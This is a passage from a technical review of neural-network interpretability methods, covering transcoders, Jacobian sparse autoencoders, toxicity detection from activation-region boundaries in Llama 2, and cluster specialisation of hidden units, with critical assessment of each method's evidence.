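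The paper also revisits addition, which earlier research had traced to 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The transcoders contained features that match these units, and removing those features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The original units may therefore describe this computation better than a lookup table does.

Original units are not always easier to read than transcoder features. A unit's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are more mixed. For common two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen to detect a phrase activated most strongly on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while original units almost never did. Neuron features are also rare in early layers.

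The same check would be useful for MOLTs. If a transform represents a group of units that tend to switch on together in the original layer, its gate and matrix should match those of the group. If they match no such group, the transform is probably a convenient approximation.

### Sparse connections between features

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) keep the original layer and describe its map in different coordinates. They train one sparse autoencoder on the layer's inputs and another on its outputs, with 32 features active in each. A penalty encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features.

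For the active features, the map between the two autoencoders has the Jacobian

J = E · W₂DW₁ · G

G holds the dictionary vectors of the active input features, and E holds the encoder rows of the active output features. The middle factor is the layer's Jacobian, with GELU's slopes on the diagonal of D. So the method uses the network's actual local map, evaluated at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the input. J is also small enough to examine, with 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries instead of the roughly one billion needed for all the features.

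On Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the penalty made J much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse. The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Farnik and colleagues also ran the method on models with random weights. J was sparser in the trained models, and the penalty increased its sparsity more in them, which is better evidence of learned structure than a good fit alone.

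They then tested whether the local map holds for larger changes by varying one input feature and measuring one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% had a linear relationship, and 10% had one that was flat at zero on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, often with a jump at the threshold. In Pythia-410M, J correctly predicted the effect of lowering an input feature by 1 for 97.7% of pairs; a typical feature had a value of 2.5.

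The jumps occur because an output feature drops to zero when it is no longer among the 32 largest. They are therefore boundaries of the autoencoder, and can't come from GELU, which is continuous. Some of the agreement may also be easy to achieve, since the penalty pushes most entries of J towards zero.

Changing one feature at a time is a weak test of linearity. The product x₁x₂ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but it isn't linear in both together. A map is reusable only if the connection between two features has about the same strength in every text where both are active, and varying one feature within a single text doesn't test that.

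A later LessWrong post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, extends sparse connections to several layers. It found that the connections were often, but not always, interpretable. Sometimes the autoencoder had split a concept into several narrower features and missed the direction the model used in its computation. A sparse map between the wrong features could look simple but be misleading.

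### Detecting toxic text from region boundaries

None of these methods uses the positions of the network's own boundaries. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, reduce them to seven numbers per layer. Four summarise the share of gates with positive inputs for each token, and three summarise each token's distance to the nearest gate boundary. For Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, this gives 224 numbers for a text, which they use to train a simple classifier:

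| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxic text, best of six existing detectors | 82.1% |
| Toxic text, all 224 numbers | 99.2% |
| Toxic text, first three layers only | 94.7% |
| Toxic text, with clean Wikipedia comments among the non-toxic examples | 89.8% |
| Recognising clean Wikipedia comments among other sources | 99.3% |

The last two rows weaken the main result. The toxic examples include Wikipedia comments, but a note in the appendix indicates that the main toxicity tests left out the clean Wikipedia comments, which the main text lists as part of the dataset. A classifier could then do well partly by recognising a text's source, which can be predicted almost perfectly from these numbers. The comparison with existing detectors is also uneven, because only the new classifier was trained on this mixture of texts.

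A more flexible classifier reached an AUC of 99.9% on a separate benchmark, above the 98.9% of the original competition's winner. All of the benchmark's comments come from Wikipedia, so the classifier can't have reached that score by recognising the source of a text. But its AUC was 100.0% for two of the six kinds of toxicity, which is hard to reconcile with the labelling mistakes that Balestriero and colleagues found in the same dataset.

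The boundaries clearly carry information about the text, but they could do so even if the maps within the regions weren't meaningful, and the method never computes those maps. Llama 2 uses SwiGLU, so the function between gate boundaries isn't affine. Other summaries of the same activations might work equally well, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

Balestriero's later work took the spline view in other directions, including the smoother activations of *Curvature Tuning* and the autoencoders of *SplInterp*.

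### Clusters taken from a trained network

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, August 2026) tested a ReLU network on data for which the right groups were known. The inputs came from well-separated Gaussian clusters, and each cluster had its own rule for the output. In the main version, the output was a cubic, sine or tanh function of the input's position along one direction, and both the function and the direction could differ between clusters.

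They trained the network without labels showing which cluster each input came from, then froze its weights. For each input, they recorded how much each active first-layer unit contributed, and used k-means to group the inputs by these contributions. They then fitted a separate predictor to each group, using input directions taken from the network's weights. New inputs went to the predictor for the nearest group.

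With up to 50 clusters, these predictors were more accurate than a single predictor for all the data and nearly as accurate as predictors fitted to the true clusters. The network had therefore learned how to tell the clusters apart and which directions mattered in each.

In a related experiment with 25 clusters, many individual units had specialised in one cluster. The table counts a unit as specialised if its weights line up closely with a single cluster's centre and predictive direction:

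| Hidden unit | Share of important units that specialised | Share of those that responded mostly to their own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% |

Randomly oriented weights produced essentially no specialised units. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified ReLU network with very small initial weights, each unit aligns with one cluster early in training.

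These groups come from the network's own units, so the experiment is closer to the spline view than a MOLT is. But each group can cover many regions, and the local predictors are flexible and nonlinear. No single affine map could reproduce a sine function across a cluster. The result shows that an ordinary network can learn a different function for each kind of input, but not that each function is close to affine.

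The researchers also built the clusters into the data and told k-means how many to find. In language, one token can belong to several kinds of input at once. A place name, for example, can also be the subject of a sentence and part of a quotation, so assigning each token to only one cluster could miss the combinations that a language model has to handle.
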